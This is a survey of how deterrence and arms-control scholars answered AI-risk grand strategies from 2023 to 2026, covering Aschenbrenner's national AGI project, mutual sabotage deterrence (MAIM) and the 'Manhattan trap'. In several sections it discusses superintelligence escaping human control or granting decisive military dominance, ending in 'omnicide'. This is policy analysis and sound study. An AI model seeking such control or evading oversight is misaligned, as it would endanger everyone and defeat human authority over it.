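# How security scholars answered the AI-risk community's grand strategies, 2023–2026

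## The two communities and the concepts they share

Since 2023, people who fear a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence have proposed grand strategies, which are plans for how a state should use all its means, from armies to trade, to secure its main long-term ends. They have proposed that a state build the most powerful AI before anyone else, sabotage any rival that tries to, or agree with rivals to stop or slow down. Scholars of deterrence, arms control and technological power have answered these proposals, and some have offered strategies of their own.

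The two groups debated each other directly in March 2025. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed that states deter one another from bidding for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the attempt. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Within days, on 13 March, three strategists at RAND, an American research organisation, replied. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) asked whether the logic of nuclear deterrence applies to AI at all.

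### Who is arguing, and from what evidence

The AI-risk community consists of researchers, advocates and company figures who argue that advanced AI could bring catastrophe or a sudden shift of power, and who plan for these outcomes. Most come from computer science, forecasting or AI companies. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed MAIM with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the company Scale AI, according to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote a widely read case for racing to superintelligence, worked at OpenAI until he lost his job in April 2024 and then founded an investment fund, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*.

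Strategists trained or work in international relations, deterrence, arms control or defence analysis. Mazarr has been a professor at the National War College and special assistant to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, according to RAND's biographical note to his *Integrated Deterrence as a Defense Planning Concept*. Karl Mueller was lead author, with Castillo and colleagues, of *Striking First*, a RAND book on when states attack first, almost twenty years before anyone proposed MAIM. RAND, which employs both men, has studied deterrence since its founding, and its *Deterrence* (2008) looks back over six decades of that work.

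The two communities also use different evidence. Aschenbrenner (2024) argued in *Situational Awareness* that models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that to think so "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph." The computing power behind leading models grows roughly threefold a year, or half an order of magnitude, and better algorithms add about as much again. Together that makes a tenfold gain each year and a ten-thousandfold gain over four. Four years had separated GPT-2, which Aschenbrenner likened to a preschooler, from GPT-4, which he likened to a smart high-schooler, so he expected another jump of that size by 2027. Much of the argument depends on this comparison with schoolchildren, which can't be measured the way growth in computing power can.

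AI-risk writers turn to scenarios when they can no longer extrapolate from trends. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a story, with dates, of how superhuman AI might arrive. The group wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the result and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. They say that trend lines support the story mainly through 2026. After that, AI begins to speed up AI research, and they think events could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster. Their best credential is an earlier scenario that one member, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote in August 2021. It correctly predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs, but it also got many things wrong.

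Strategists more often start from a historical case and ask what made it turn out as it did. For example, Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how Washington learned of the first Soviet atomic test because British and American weather aircraft carried paper filters that caught radioactive particles. Even then, some senior officials refused to believe it. Nobody is likely to have a comparable way to detect the first superintelligence. Used this way, nuclear history predicts very little about AI, but it does show that Cold War deterrence depended on each side being able to tell what the other had, a condition that may be missing now.

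This method is weak because no state has ever faced a superintelligence, so all of its cases involve something else. The field also came late to the subject. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that scholars of international relations have studied AI's effect on war mostly by looking at systems confined to one domain.

The two communities' methods are most similar in their use of scenario games. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, reports on its *About Us* page that it has run its own game more than thirty times. Each game takes four hours and starts in April 2027, when an American company has a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. Most runs end in superintelligence, all include cyberattacks, and a few escalate to a world war.

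*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND game about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Players first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. Then an American company announces that it has reached AGI and asks for government support. The players have to decide whether to believe these claims and then recommend a course to the president. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an entente with Beijing.

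So the games are decent evidence of how officials might reason under pressure. They are hardly evidence of whether AGI is near or how valuable it would be to the state that gets it first, because designers and players already assume answers to both questions.

### Where the communities overlap

Several people belong to both communities. Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on AI, which in 2021 called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Jason Matheny researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked at the same commission and later became president of RAND. The *AI 2027* team thanks Matt Chessen, who co-wrote the RAND report on the two moonshots, for reviewing its draft.

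MAIM also drew scrutiny from within AI policy. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, broke the argument into three claims and weighed the case for and against each. The AI Safety Fundamentals courses, whose students are mostly new to AI risk, added a recording of the reply by Rehman and colleagues to their resources.

Training also does not predict whether a person favors speed or caution. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes arguments from both communities. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argued that a faster and more open race might be safer, because the long, murky period before AGI invites miscalculation. Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, argued that the speed of the race is itself the danger.

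RAND's Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, which co-commissioned that collection, discloses gifts made or recommended by donors active in AI risk, including Open Philanthropy, Longview and Jaan Tallinn.

### Proposals and answers, 2023–2026

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, publishes an open letter asking AI labs to pause training of their most powerful systems for at least six months.
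- 4 June 2024: Aschenbrenner publishes *Situational Awareness*, which forecasts a US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.
- 2 August 2024: Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, disputes the assumptions behind the 2027 date.
- November 2024: A US congressional commission on China recommends a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, in words that Rendall and colleagues quote.
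- March 2025: Hendrycks and colleagues propose MAIM.
- 13 March 2025: Rehman and colleagues reply from RAND.
- 14 August 2025: A guest writer in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that states cannot reliably watch one another's progress.
- September 2025: RAND and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania, publish the collection by Kreps and colleagues.
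- 22 September 2025: Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer MAIM's critics.
- 9 March 2026: Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, look for prerequisites that rival camps could share.
- 27 April 2026: Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the AI ecosystem hard to knock out.
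- 6 July 2026: Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes the case for resilience as a competitive advantage.
- October 2026: Rendall and colleagues urge the United States to put AI safety ahead of racing.

Two more RAND pieces belong with these. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* offers mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of war, and *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* argues for prioritizing a long-term effort to spread AI over a rush to invent it.

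### The shared vocabulary

A chess program that can beat every human at chess but do nothing else is narrow AI. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A single such system would outdo the best chemist at chemistry and the best programmer at programming. IAPS's definition requires a system to exceed human abilities in every domain of strategic importance to governments.

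The fast route there is an intelligence explosion, in which AI does AI research and each improved AI does the next round faster. In an example from the AI Futures Project, human researchers halve the cost of training a model of a given quality every year. If AI made progress a hundred times faster, the cost would halve every 3.65 days. With room for only five to ten more halvings before diminishing returns and physical limits set in, the burst would end after roughly 18 to 37 days. A rival a few months behind might still lose in that time. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues thought the early stages were arguably already visible in the work that coding agents do on AI. They also give the sceptics' reply that a brilliant idea must still get through procurement and production before it changes anything.

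A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. The Modern War Institute essay quotes a comparison to the conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs. An ordinary lead falls well short of this. For example, only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it could not dictate to the Soviet Union.

Nuclear weapons have since made it even harder for one great power to dominate another. A state has a secure second strike if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. The standard example is a missile submarine hidden in the ocean, which can retaliate even if the attacker destroys every silo and airfield on land. According to the thesis of the nuclear revolution, this mutual vulnerability ended the conquest of one great power by another. To dominate a nuclear-armed rival, the owner of a superintelligence would need it to do something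 specific, such as find the rival's submarines or stop its missiles in flight.

The two main forms of deterrence are denial and punishment. Swan, in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, explains denial with the example of a parked car. Cameras and a lack of valuables inside persuade a thief that the attempt will probably fail or yield little. Punishment deters the thief through the prospect of prison. In the case of AI, a threat to wreck a rival's data centre before it produces a superintelligence is denial, while a threat of sanctions once the superintelligence exists is punishment. A state that fears sabotage can also use either form. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller describes how such a state could harden and hide its facilities or threaten retaliation, which is hard to make credible when nobody can prove who did the damage.

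Much of this reasoning rests on realism, the family of theories in which states, with no authority above them, put their own security and relative power first. Churchill, for example, had opposed communism all his life but allied Britain with Stalin in 1941 because Germany threatened them both. Hendrycks and colleagues build much of their argument on the realist premise that no state can rely on a rival's good intentions, which makes a rival close to superintelligence a threat whatever it says it wants.

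The same absence of authority produces the security dilemma, in which one state's measures for its own safety make others less safe and provoke a response. For example, a government builds missile defences to protect its cities. Its rival doubts that its own missiles would get through, so it builds more, and both are worse off though neither meant to attack. Rendall and colleagues expect an intense security dilemma over AI because some writers believe that whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world.

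One possible response is a preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. For example, Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, when Iraq was years away from being able to use a nuclear bomb. A pre-emptive attack aims to forestall an assault that looks imminent, which is how Israel justified its 1967 strike on Egypt's air force. Sabotaging an unfinished AI project would nearly always be preventive, so leaders would be acting on a forecast, which could be wrong. Mueller points out that a disarming first strike by AI may be a technical fantasy, but that a government could still attack if it were convinced its rival would soon be able to launch one.

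## The case for a national project to build superintelligence first

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for a national AGI project, a state-led or state-directed programme to build AGI or superintelligence before rivals do. His argument starts with forecasts about computing and ends with an American-led global settlement, and a reader can accept the early steps while rejecting the later ones.

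### From trend lines to a government project

In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his essay, Aschenbrenner adds a third source of progress, "unhobbling", to the trends in computing power and algorithms behind his 2027 date for AGI. Unhobbling means freeing abilities a model already has by letting it reason in steps, use tools and work as an agent. He cites MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions, as evidence that skeptics keep being proved wrong. The best models solved about 5% of the problems in 2021, 50% by mid-2022 and over 90% by 2024, although a survey of researchers had predicted minimal progress. He concedes that AI companies are running out of internet text to train on, and that without new methods their models would plateau.

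He expects an intelligence explosion once models can do an AI researcher's job. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* he estimates that the chips available by 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, soon at ten or more times human speed. They would share a limited supply of computers for their experiments, so he doesn't think a million times more effort would make progress a million times faster. He assumes a tenfold gain, enough to fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. The explosion might take a couple of years longer if the last parts of the job proved hard to automate. The rest of the argument depends heavily on the tenfold figure, which is a judgment.

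In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War as his model for what such a lead would do in war. The American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. It won the ground war in 100 hours with 292 dead, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. If superintelligence compressed a century of military research into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could create a similar gap, and in a rapid intelligence explosion a few months might be enough. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could disarm even a nuclear power.

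China was well behind in 2024, but he saw a clear path for it to catch up by outbuilding the United States and stealing the algorithms. Chinese AI chips gave perhaps a third to half as much performance for the money as American ones, but a determined state could afford the extra cost. He expected electricity to limit the largest data centres more than chips would, and in a decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total.

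Aschenbrenner worried more about theft. A finished model is a file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. The algorithms are even easier to steal, because an employee could explain a key one in an hour's call. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he estimates that stolen algorithms would help China as much as a computing cluster ten or more times larger. He argues that only a government can vet staff thoroughly enough, threaten leakers with prison and guard data centres like military bases. RAND has since found that algorithmic insights are far harder to contain than weights, because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. So a government project might protect the finished model fairly well and still lose the ideas behind it. Aschenbrenner is more hopeful, because he thinks only dozens of people at a company need to know the details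 of any one breakthrough.

He infers from all this that the American government will take charge by 2027 or 2028. *IV. The Project* compares the moment to March 2020, when the government went within weeks from playing down Covid to spending trillions of dollars. He expects the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily and work for the Pentagon somewhat as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, rather than be nationalised outright. Congress would pay for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

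Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO members would join a pact modelled on the Quebec Agreement, under which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb. Other countries, including non-democracies, would give up their own superintelligence projects in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that the coalition would not use superintelligence to attack them. The coalition would make China an offer once China had clearly lost the race.

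Aschenbrenner presents his main claim, that a national project will happen, as a forecast rather than a recommendation. He argues that no government would leave a weapon of this kind to a start-up. But he also plainly wants the project to happen, and to start early. In *V. Parting Thoughts* he calls his outlook "AGI Realism", whose tenets include that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that America must lead.

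The premises about computing power, algorithms and automated research are technical, and computer scientists can test them. Other premises are strategic because they depend on how states behave: whether China will race, whether a government can keep the secrets, whether allies would join, and whether a beaten China would take the deal. The premise of a decisive military lead is both technical and strategic, because it depends on what a superintelligence could invent and on what the rival does in the meantime. Aschenbrenner supports the technical premises with measured trends and the strategic ones mostly with analogies to the 1940s.

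### Others who want democracies to lead

Five months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, listed a Manhattan Project for AGI first among its recommendations. It suggested supporting the project with multi-year federal contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the supplies they need.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, shared the premise about the lead but did not call for a state project. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its supply of chips, slow its adversaries' access to them and use AI to gain what he called "robust military superiority". The coalition would then offer the benefits of AI to a widening circle of countries in return for their support, until even its adversaries did better by joining than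 by competing. He hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the West's position at the end of the Cold War. By late 2026 he was also calling for a slowdown in frontier AI development.

Some military writers agree with the goal. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, argues that the "Free World" must win the AGI race and avert the risks superintelligence would pose to the winner. It calls for the military profession to advise policymakers on both tasks.

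### The timeline

Early critics questioned the forecast before the strategy. *The AI guys meet national security*, from June 2024, dismissed much of the essay as a restatement of the old idea of a technological singularity. In August, Kannegieter identified four leaps of faith in the forecast: that GPT-4 was as smart as a good high-school student, that models can reason, that training data won't run out, and that researchers will stop models from making things up. On ARC, a set of abstract puzzles designed to need no language, the best model scored 43%, while people averaged 84%. GPT-4 got fewer than one in ten sums right once the numbers reached five digits.

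This part of the critique has held up poorly. Later models have passed these tests, and by October 2026 Rendall and colleagues could cite writers who hold that AGI has already arrived. Aschenbrenner usually answered such objections by saying that people who bet against deep learning lose, and he was right about reasoning.

Kannegieter also had a political objection, which does not depend on what models can do. Leaders who think that national survival will be decided within a few years can justify almost anything. Fear that one country after another would fall to communism led the United States to fight in Vietnam and back coups in Latin America. With ten more years, researchers could make progress on safety and governments could build some trust. Drastic steps such as nationalising AI companies or shutting out foreign researchers might then be unnecessary.

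Aschenbrenner argues for starting early because he thinks the government will step in whatever anyone advises, and that if it waits until the intelligence explosion is under way, the secrets will already have been stolen. This is a good reason to secure the AI companies now, which would be worth doing even if AGI came ten years later than he predicts. It is a weaker reason to merge them, because a merger would be hard to undo if his forecast turned out to be wrong.

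### What happens when AI becomes a security matter

Some critics within the AI-risk community objected to how Aschenbrenner framed the problem. They drew on securitisation theory, which studies how an issue comes to count as a matter of security. In this theory, someone with authority declares a threat to survival, an audience accepts the claim, and previously unthinkable measures become legitimate. For example, if air pollution from a power station just across a border killed ten people a year in the neighbouring country, nobody would expect that country to bomb the station, but many people would expect it to bomb the same site if a missile launched from there killed five.

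In 2023, Nathan Sears applied the theory to ten threats to all of humanity, from atomic energy to the loss of biodiversity. Sears found that the great powers tended to fail when they came to treat a threat as a contest between nations. After 1945, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union both had the chance to put atomic energy under international control, but each chose to protect itself with atomic bombs. States responded much better to the hole in the ozone layer because they treated it as a danger to everyone.

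On this view, Aschenbrenner's forecast could be partly self-fulfilling. Officials who hear that China is the threat will race, which will give China a reason to race too. In late 2026 Rendall and colleagues still judged that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. The critics also doubted that the United States would use its lead to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner hopes. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany's bomb programme had failed, and in the late 1950s Washington hurried to close a "missile gap" that did not exist.

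Defenders of Aschenbrenner replied that politicians hostile to talk of AI safety might still listen to national security officials, and they asked what the alternative was if neither a pause nor a common front was likely. They also pointed out that Sears counts a case as a failure only if the response was too weak to deal with the danger, so the finding that failures are dangerous is partly true by definition.

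A larger problem with the comparison is that the atomic bomb, unlike the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, could win a war and had just ended one. Perhaps the great powers competed over the bomb because of what it could do, and would have done so whatever anyone called it. If superintelligence is as useful in war as Aschenbrenner believes, changing the language might not do much to stop a race. The German bomb and the missile gap are stronger examples, because in both cases the United States kept racing when it had no rival to beat.

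### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant Aschenbrenner's premises that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and care above all about survival. They argue that these premises make a race self-defeating.

If the United States pulls ahead, China has a strong reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the project finishes, since afterwards it would be too late. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this. China might not have noticed what is at stake, but then the United States has no need to race. The United States might hide its progress, but a project this large would be visible in its power use, its supply chains and its researchers' movements. Or China might hold off because it thinks it can win, but then the race is close and nobody has time to spare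 for safety. Chinese spying would erase the American lead if it succeeded and give China more reason to attack if it failed.

The same premises make it more likely that the winner loses control of the system it builds. If superintelligence improved armies gradually, rivals would have time to copy it or step in, so a decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in ability. Methods of control are also most likely to fail during a sudden jump. And if the system obeys, the few people who command it could use it against their own government as easily as against a foreign one.

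Katzke and Futerman model the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it believes the other will hold back too. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state does best to hold back if it expects its rival to do so, since 10 is more than 2, and to race if it expects its rival to race, since 1 is more than 0. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint yields 10*p* on average and racing yields 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so restraint is the better choice whenever *p* is above one in nine.

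With these numbers, the two sides need little trust to avoid a race. But that result depends on valuing a solo win at only 2. If winning alone were worth 12, each side would do better by racing whatever its rival did, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race although both would prefer mutual restraint. That is close to how Aschenbrenner sees it. The dispute is about how good it would be to win, which depends on the risks of war, loss of control and tyranny at home, and nobody has good estimates of those.

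Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows how a cautious state could still end up racing. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. If it considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it will build. Restraint would be the safer choice only if an agreement reduced the chance of China building one to below 10%, which is why they emphasize verification, or how each side checks that the other complies.

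Aschenbrenner had already argued in *The Free World Must Prevail* that no such agreement would hold. In the 1980s the superpowers could safely cut their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of weapons, so a country that cheated by building a few more gained little. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could win by cheating. He would rather the United States have a lead of about two years. It could then pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion if its safety tests looked bad, which it couldn't do with a lead of two months.

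A two-year lead does not get him out of the trap, because it would also give China its strongest motive to attack. Aschenbrenner himself expects "tremendous" incentives to strike first, and he would offer China a deal partly to head off a last-ditch attack. The deal looks like the weakest part of his plan, because China would have to trust a promise of non-interference from a state that would soon be able to break it with impunity.

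Aschenbrenner has a better answer to the worry about tyranny at home. He argues that if the government doesn't control superintelligence, a company's chief executive will, and he would rather trust courts, Congress and officers who refuse illegal orders. He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's leaders, and he notes that the original Manhattan Project was kept secret even from the vice president. A year later, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) treated the chain of command as a problem in its own right, alongside spies, supply chains and the physical security of data centres.

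### What Washington has done

By December 2026 the United States had no project of the kind Aschenbrenner forecast. Dubach's blog post *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, which checks the essay's predictions as of May 2026, found that most of those about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course, but most of the political ones had not. The companies had not merged, Congress had not voted trillions, and the democracies had not formed a coalition. Export controls, which Aschenbrenner had praised as a way to keep advanced chips from China, had loosened.

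The closest thing to such a project, in name, is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but its subject is science. It directs the Department of Energy to join federal supercomputers and datasets into a platform where researchers can train models and use AI agents to work on problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. It neither merges the AI companies nor puts the government in command of their most advanced models, and an executive order can't appropriate the sums Aschenbrenner had in mind.

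The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and AI companies signed in September 2026, is no closer to a national project to build superintelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, and the accord's commitments are voluntary. Six companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, but they remain competitors.

Trump does talk about AI as a race. Rendall and colleagues quote his September 2026 statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his administration's promise to win by removing "unnecessary regulatory barriers". That approach leaves AI development to private companies, which Aschenbrenner thought no government would tolerate. His forecast runs to 2028, so it could still come true.

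## The case for deterrence by mutual sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang agree with Aschenbrenner that AI could put one country far ahead of the rest once it does AI research without human help, a process they call an intelligence recursion. They disagree with him about what other countries would do in the meantime. Katzke and Futerman treat a rival's motive to attack as a reason not to race. Hendrycks and colleagues think the same motive could keep the peace, because a government that expects its rivals to wreck a bid for superintelligence has little reason to make one.

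### How the threat works

Suppose China is about to start an intelligence recursion. If its researchers keep control of the resulting AI, Beijing might soon have weapons that cancel the American nuclear deterrent. If they lose control, the AI could endanger everyone, Americans included. Washington can't accept either outcome, so it doesn't need to work out which will happen. Beijing would reason the same way about an American project. The Center for AI Safety puts this dilemma at the start of its summary of the strategy. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that even a country's allies would have cause for alarm, since they too would suffer if that country lost control of its AI.

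In the podcast *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks supposed that superintelligence might arrive about a year after a recursion began, which would give rivals some time to act.

Saboteurs would also have many targets. The computers behind a leading model fill buildings so large and hot that a state can't easily hide them or put them underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and bring the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Engineers would struggle to cool it, or to enlarge it if the next model needed ten times as many chips, and saboteurs could strike during the years of construction. Most AI companies have lax security, according to Hendrycks and Khoja, and powerful states could block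 the supply of the best AI chips for months or years.

The means of disruption escalate from spying to covert interference that engineers might mistake for ordinary faults, then to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres or their power stations, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. The precedent for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary.

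A country doesn't need to be good at AI to use any of these. Russia has little chance of building superintelligence first, so it has more reason to stop whoever might. Since any country could be sabotaged, the threat should slow everyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that in a race, each side tries to hold its rival back while speeding up its own work, whereas mutual deterrence slows both sides. Governments could still compete over robots, drones and chips.

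### How it differs from mutual assured destruction

MAIM and mutual assured destruction (MAD) have in common that each side stays exposed to the other and knows it. Most other features differ.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | A nuclear attack | A rival's approach to superintelligence, above all an intelligence recursion |
| What the action does | Punishes the attacker afterwards | Stops the project before it succeeds |
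| What a state needs | Weapons that survive a first strike | Some way to reach the rival's project |
| Does it matter who acted? | Yes, because the victim must retaliate against the right country | No, because the project fails whoever sabotaged it |
| What stays exposed | Cities | Data centres, preferably far from cities |
| How long it lasts | Decades so far | Some years, until states can set up something easier to verify |

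Several critics had faulted MAIM for lacking features that made MAD work, such as reliable retaliation and a clear way to identify the attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja replied in a September 2025 essay that this was the wrong standard, because MAIM is preemption and doesn't depend on retaliation or attribution. They compared it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Khoja thought the essay perhaps made the case for AI deterrence better than the original paper had.

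The clarification was needed because *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed by the same authors in the week of the launch, had said that the United States must make clear that a rival's destabilising project "will provoke retaliation". The top of the ladder, where a state threatens things unrelated to AI, is also a form of punishment. So MAIM is mostly deterrence by denial, with some punishment in reserve.

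"Preemption" isn't quite the right word either, because no attack would be imminent when a recursion began. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, the post with which Hendrycks launched the paper, uses a better word in its summary, where states "preventively" sabotage each other's projects. Hendrycks and Khoja would probably reply that waiting for the superweapon would be too late, and they argue that a bid for total dominance can itself count as an act of war.

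This difference affects how often states would carry out the threat. A government that retaliates with nuclear weapons has already lost its cities and gains almost nothing by destroying the enemy's, whereas one that sabotages a rival's AI project gets what it wanted, at least if the rival doesn't hit back. The threat of sabotage is therefore easier to believe than a nuclear one, but states might also carry it out fairly often. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this at the lower levels of the ladder, where they think a state can use a small act of sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line.

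### A forecast and a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues make a descriptive claim and a prescriptive one, which are easy to confuse. They claim that states will sabotage dangerous AI projects whether or not anyone recommends it, so MAIM is the default. They also claim that states should accept this condition and make it safer.

They have put the descriptive claim in several ways. The paper says MAIM is already the default. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* says the world is "already approaching" something like it, and in TIME they expected it to become the default as nations recognized the possibility. Hendrycks was more careful with Frazier and colleagues, saying that he was describing where the world might be later, not how China thought in March 2025. The claim is easiest to defend as a forecast of what leaders will do once they believe that superintelligence is close.

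Oscar Delaney of IAPS put numbers on it. He took the case in which the United States leads and China does the sabotage, and split the forecast into three steps:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence (about 70%).
- Given that, China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage (about 60%).
- Given both, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

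Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that the whole sequence happens. The figures are one researcher's judgments, but they show that a sequence can be unlikely even when each step seems more likely than not. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also says that a regime of threatened sabotage may be the default, but expresses considerable uncertainty about whether it would arise or hold. Rendall and colleagues think much depends on what leaders can see. They find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's seemingly harmless research, but think it might take that risk if the rival's AI were plainly improving itself very quickly.

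Hendrycks and colleagues make their recommendations because states left to themselves could act too early, act on bad intelligence, or retaliate more harshly than anyone intended. They want each government to make its escalation ladder known in advance, so that a rival doesn't mistake a cyberattack on one AI project for the start of a war. They also want states to put large data centres in remote places, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack on one doesn't black out a city.

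States would also need to agree on what they are deterring. The clearest candidate for a red line is an intelligence recursion, while running a chatbot for millions of customers would be acceptable. Governments could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections that would tell the two apart. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory to check for hidden deployments. For AI, they suggest that an inspecting AI could read a project's code on site and report only whether it complied, which would keep the code secret. Such inspectors don't exist yet in a form that rivals would trust, and Hendrycks and colleagues call the idea speculative. They also propose joint off-switches, which would let several states halt a project together.

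Hendrycks and colleagues' most counterintuitive advice is that states should leave their data centres vulnerable by agreeing not to fortify their AI projects. They draw an analogy with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers agreed to limit their missile defences because a side that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if a project became secure against hackers and other saboteurs, only missiles could stop it, and any crisis would start near the top of the escalation ladder.

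The standoff is meant to be temporary. It gives governments more time, and fear of sabotage gives each of them a reason to accept inspections it would otherwise refuse. If humanity eventually chooses to attempt a recursion, Hendrycks and colleagues want it done slowly, in a controlled setting and with extensive oversight. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that other states might accept a recursion if they had a clear share in the benefits.

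One reader objected that *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* treated outcomes as inevitable while also arguing for them, which looked like an attempt at a self-fulfilling prophecy. A paper can do both without contradiction, since MAD was also a condition that the superpowers first found themselves in and later chose to preserve. But the advice depends on the forecast. If China would sabotage an American project anyway, agreed rules make accidents less likely. If it wouldn't, persuading Beijing that it should and leaving the data centres open to attack creates a new danger. Delaney lists both steps, raising China's concern about a race and forgoing the strongest cybersecurity, among the policies that would suit someone who prefers MAIM to an American race.

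### Against an American Manhattan Project

Hendrycks most wanted to replace the previous year's strategy of a national project. He and his co-authors picture a compound in the American desert where the government has sent the country's AI chips and its best researchers, many of them inevitably Chinese citizens. Like Katzke and Futerman, they think nobody could hide such a project.

They draw the possible outcomes as a tree. China may sabotage the project, which leads to a serious escalation between the two countries. If it doesn't, either side could win the race and then lose control of the recursion, which ends in "omnicide", the death of everyone. If China wins and keeps control, it could crush the United States. If the United States wins and keeps control, it may get a superweapon and crush China, or it may get nothing decisive. In that last case, the balance of power barely changes, but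 Beijing still treats the attempt as a grave provocation.

So the project achieves its purpose only if China stands by, the United States stays ahead, the researchers keep control and the AI yields a superweapon. If each of these had a 70% chance, given the ones before it, all four would happen only about 24% of the time. But Hendrycks and colleagues attach no probabilities to their tree. Their view that escalation is the typical outcome is a judgment, as is Aschenbrenner's view that a big enough lead would bring China to terms.

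The tree also starts with an American decision to go ahead, so it omits the case in which the United States holds back and China doesn't, which was Aschenbrenner's main worry. The authors answered in TIME that the United States would sabotage the Chinese project. Their case against racing therefore depends on MAIM working. A reader who doubts that sabotage could stop China can accept everything in the tree and still think the United States has to race.

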